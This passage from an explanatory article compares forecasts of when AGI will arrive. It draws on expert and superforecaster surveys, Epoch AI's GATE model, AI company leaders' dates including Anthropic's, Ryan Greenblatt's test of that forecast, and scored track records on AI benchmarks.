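The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives a date of about 2057. The superforecasters' overall median is also later than 2047.

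The conversion is approximate because it multiplies the medians of answers to two different questions. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 90%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving this century, and a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. An exact figure requires multiplying each panellist's two answers first, which gives 18%, 40% and 27%, and then taking the median, which is 27%.

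LEAP's definition is in some ways easier to meet than HLMI. It excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper. Yet LEAP's experts gave a later date than AI researchers had given for HLMI two and a half years earlier. This may be partly because a majority of the panel has to recognise AGI, which could take some time after it exists. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who publish at AI conferences.

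Among the panel's experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level of AI impact by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. The panel may still have been too cautious in the short term. Its median forecast for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

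### Epoch AI: individuals and a model

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the computing power, data and algorithms behind AI. The 2025 estimates of an AGI date that people attributed to it came from an economic model and from individual researchers, who disagreed with each other, rather than from a survey.

In March 2025 two of those researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, debated when AGI would arrive. Barnett had written the main Metaculus question. Erdil explained why he expected a long wait in an essay that month, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. One reason was Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find hard what people find easy. Rapid gains in mathematics and programming may therefore be a poor guide to how soon AI will manage the ordinary parts of a job. Erdil also doubted that AI could speed up its own development through better software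 alone, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and cannot multiply chips as quickly as they can multiply AI programmers.

In an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. That is close to the survey date for HLMI, although his milestone excludes physical work. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, said in the same interview that his date was somewhat earlier. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett left Epoch that spring to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so these views are weak evidence of what Epoch's staff thought later in the year.

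Epoch's model, GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), also appeared in March 2025. It links AI development to the wider economy in a loop. Spending on chips and research raises "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), which allows AI to automate a larger share of tasks. Automation raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more chips and research. The model projects investment, automation and economic growth over time, and users can change its assumptions and rerun it.

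GATE's date for full automation depends heavily on how much effective compute full automation is assumed to require. Nobody has measured that quantity, and a higher assumed requirement gives a later date. The model is more useful for showing how investment and growth would respond under a given assumption than for judging whether Erdil's estimate of 2045 is too late.

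## Company leaders' dates and the dispute over whom to trust

The heads of AI companies gave some of the earliest dates. In early 2025 they were saying that AGI would arrive in two to five years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd's comparison of five groups of forecasters for 80,000 Hours. Todd noted that it was unclear what the leaders meant by AGI.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was more specific. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that Anthropic was the only AI company he knew of with an official forecast. The forecast is for "powerful AI", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do through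 a computer, and would work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The table shows how people at Anthropic and OpenAI worded their dates.

| Statement | Milestone | Date given | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | "could"; might take much longer |
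| Amodei, early 2025 | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 2026 or 2027 | "possibly"; "almost certainly" by 2030 |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or 2027 | "could emerge as soon as" |
| Anthropic's blog post on that submission, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect" |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | "I think we'll be there" |
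| Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Automated AI research | March 2028 | An internal goal; "may be quite wrong" |

The blog post attributed the "we expect" forecast to Amodei's essay, which had said only "could". The submission was also more cautious about 2027 than the blog post was, but it said without qualification that someone would build powerful AI during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50% by early 2027.

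### Reasons to listen to the leaders, and reasons not to

Todd thinks company leaders' forecasts deserve some weight because the leaders know the technology, see the next generation of models before outsiders do, and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But they also tend to be optimistic about AI, they need to raise money, and their past forecasts have been too early. He expects progress to take longer than they say, though perhaps by only a few years.

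Critics of his article wanted to discount the leaders' forecasts much more heavily. One compared the leaders to cryptocurrency executives predicting its future. Another said that Elon Musk had promised fully self-driving Teslas within about a year almost every year since 2015, and suspected Amodei of the same habit. In 2023 Amodei had said that human-level AI of a sort could be two or three years away, and in early 2025 he was still talking about 2026 or 2027. Defenders replied that these dates were for different milestones, first a model that could pass for an educated person in an hour's conversation and later one that could do original scientific work.

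A third critic noted that Anthropic reportedly expected to earn $34.5 billion in 2027, which seemed too little for a company about to create a country of geniuses. That projection proved far too low, as Anthropic was already earning at a rate of $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to Wiblin.

Early access to models probably helps most with short-range forecasts. Someone who has used a model due for release next spring knows roughly what AI will be able to do then, but not how many problems must still be solved before a model could run a laboratory.

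### Testing Anthropic's forecast

Greenblatt wanted a version of Anthropic's forecast that could turn out to be clearly false. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, take over the remote scientific work of most individual companies or laboratories, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast would have failed if AI obviously could do none of these things by the start of July 2027.

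To find out what would have to happen first, he then compressed the schedule of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. On this schedule, by March 2026 AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person a day. This would rise to two-week tasks by June and tasks of many months by September. AI would automate research engineering by December 2026 and the rest of AI research by February 2027.

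Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Extending the trend gave 16 hours by the end of 2026, or 3 hours if AI had to succeed 80% of the time. Both are far short of the months that the schedule required.

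Greenblatt expected AI to speed up its own development and break the trend eventually, but not soon enough. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times faster, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because it also depends on things like computing power. He also expected a long tail of awkward skills to delay full automation, and possibly another one to four years between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI. He had more sympathy for the argument that the trend was too young to trust, because AI could barely do independent programming 18 months earlier.

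Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. The 80% figure passed three hours in May, seven months early, and by July models often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, according to Wiblin. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had underestimated how well AI could do large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. On those jobs, it could handle tasks about 20 times longer than it could on METR's tests, but he had expected them to be only four times longer. He still found its judgement poor when he tried to automate research projects.

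Even so, progress has fallen behind the schedule that Anthropic's date implies. AI had not fully automated research engineering by early December 2026. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 also seems to have been too early, since Anthropic said in mid-2026 that Claude wrote 80% of its own code.

Anthropic's date for powerful AI has not yet passed, but Amodei now seems to expect it later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI is likely if AI keeps improving with more computing power for "only a year or two longer", which would put it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* guessed in 2025 that the original date was a "slightly stale" company line that Anthropic would update or quietly drop.

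If the forecast fails, that will be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgement. A forecaster who gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving on time would have given failure a 50% chance, while Greenblatt gave it 94%. Failure would therefore favour Greenblatt by 0.94 / 0.50, or about 1.9 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should then put about 65% on Greenblatt's view. If powerful AI did arrive on time, the ratio would be about 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

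### Todd's comparison of five groups

Todd compared the dates by which each group gave AGI a 25% chance.

| Group | 25% chance by | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | See the next models; most right recently | Biased selection; incentive to hype; no forecasting expertise; too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | Understand the technology; less biased selection | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
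| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2027 | Good at near-term forecasting; interested in AI | Apparently selected for interest in AI; skill may not carry over to the long term |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Good at near-term forecasting | Know less about AI; some forecasts already wrong; answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Extremely good record; know more about AI | Selected even more for thinking AI important; skill may not carry over |

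The leaders' entry appears to be Todd's own estimate, since "two to five years" is not a probability. In 2022 the researchers thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they changed this to 2025, although AI could arguably already do it. Todd concluded that no group was reliable enough to rule AGI before 2030 in or out.

His table lists the last three groups under the same definition of AGI, but their original questions differ. The superforecasters answered in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and Hadshar reproduces the wording. Their question matches the Metaculus one except that the system has to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge instead of assembling a model car. Samotsvety, a team with strong records in forecasting contests, used only a Turing test. The machine had to pass for a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could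 consult experts, and Samotsvety told its members to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter.

### What changes when the crowd changes

The tournament's superforecasters had a median of 2060 when it closed on 31 October 2022, while Metaculus showed 2040 on the same day. The Metaculus question was harder because it required a robot, so the criteria cannot explain its earlier date. The gap must come from who answered or from how their answers were combined. Who answered clearly mattered, because the tournament's experts had a median of 2046 on the same question as the superforecasters.

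In January 2023, Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. Their individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. They had an advantage over the tournament's superforecasters, who had made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance by 2035 and 50% by 2060, which implies a little under 20% by late 2042 if the probability rises linearly. Samotsvety's estimate for late 2042 had risen from 32% a few months earlier to about 50% in January, so more than half of the gap between the two groups came from that revision. Samotsvety's members said they had spent more time with the latest AI systems and relied less on general historical base rates.

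Forecasts can depend as much on the question as on who answers it. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants about AI that could cheaply and fully replace human labour, or change the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, whereas the superforecasters who answered the tournament's AGI question had given AGI a 50% chance by 2060. More people answered the later survey, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

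Todd gave the superforecasters little weight because they answered before ChatGPT was released, knew little about AI, had already been wrong about the growth of computing power used in training, and had proved their skill on short-term political questions. One critic accused him of playing down expert opinion when it contradicted his argument. The critic asked why he discounted AI researchers for lacking forecasting skill but began an article on the subject by quoting chief executives.

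In 2023, Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted several published forecasts and weighted the forecasts accordingly. Samotsvety received 40% of the weight, Metaculus 23%, Ajeya Cotra 17%, Holden Karnofsky 12% and the 2022 survey of AI researchers 8%. The weighted combination had a median of 2045. Staff rated formal models separately, and those combined to a median of 2089, mainly because models based on historical base rates gave a large probability that AGI would take centuries. The weights reflect the beliefs of a few well-informed people, and nobody could check them against results.

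### Track records

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the tournament's questions. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups were especially surprised that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

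This supports Todd's doubts about superforecasters on AI, but it doesn't show that the experts forecast well. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics like climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a formula that extended current trends. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so it is little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

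The best test for 2025 itself is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes how 421 people, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, predicted the year's results between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Half expected HLMI, the AI Impacts survey's milestone, by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI published the scores.

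| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

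The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Part of the error on Cybench came from the survey, which listed the best score so far as 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%. Adding those ten points to the forecast would still leave it ten points too low. The starting figure for revenue was also out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given a forecast that was too low, at $19.2 billion.

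People who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that accurate benchmark forecasts from a group whose median HLMI forecast was 2030 would naively suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030.

That inference fails because a date for AGI depends on both how fast benchmark scores will rise and how much will remain to be done once they are high. Suppose two people both expect a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. One thinks AGI will follow five years later, while the other thinks it will take another 25 because running a business or a research programme is much harder than solving well-defined problems. A score of 40.7% matches what both expected, so it gives no reason to prefer either date. Lifland and Erdil, whose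 AGI dates were more than a decade apart, disagreed largely about how much would remain to be done once scores were high.

The survey was also a weak test of the first belief. Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, so they amount to fewer than five independent results. Since nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, few of those with "later" dates resembled people who expect AGI in the second half of the century. It would help more to have evidence on whether training AI on tasks with checkable answers also makes it better at messy work, a question Wiblin still listed as unresolved in July 2026.

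The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel made less accurate forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, in late 2025 they predicted a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment, the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had between them already solved three.

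Superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AGI 14 years later than the experts did. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than its experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

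Early results for 2026 show that some forecasts were too fast and others too slow. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, scored ten predictions from January and found that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. By August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was still nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra did not automatically raise her probability of more extreme milestones, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.
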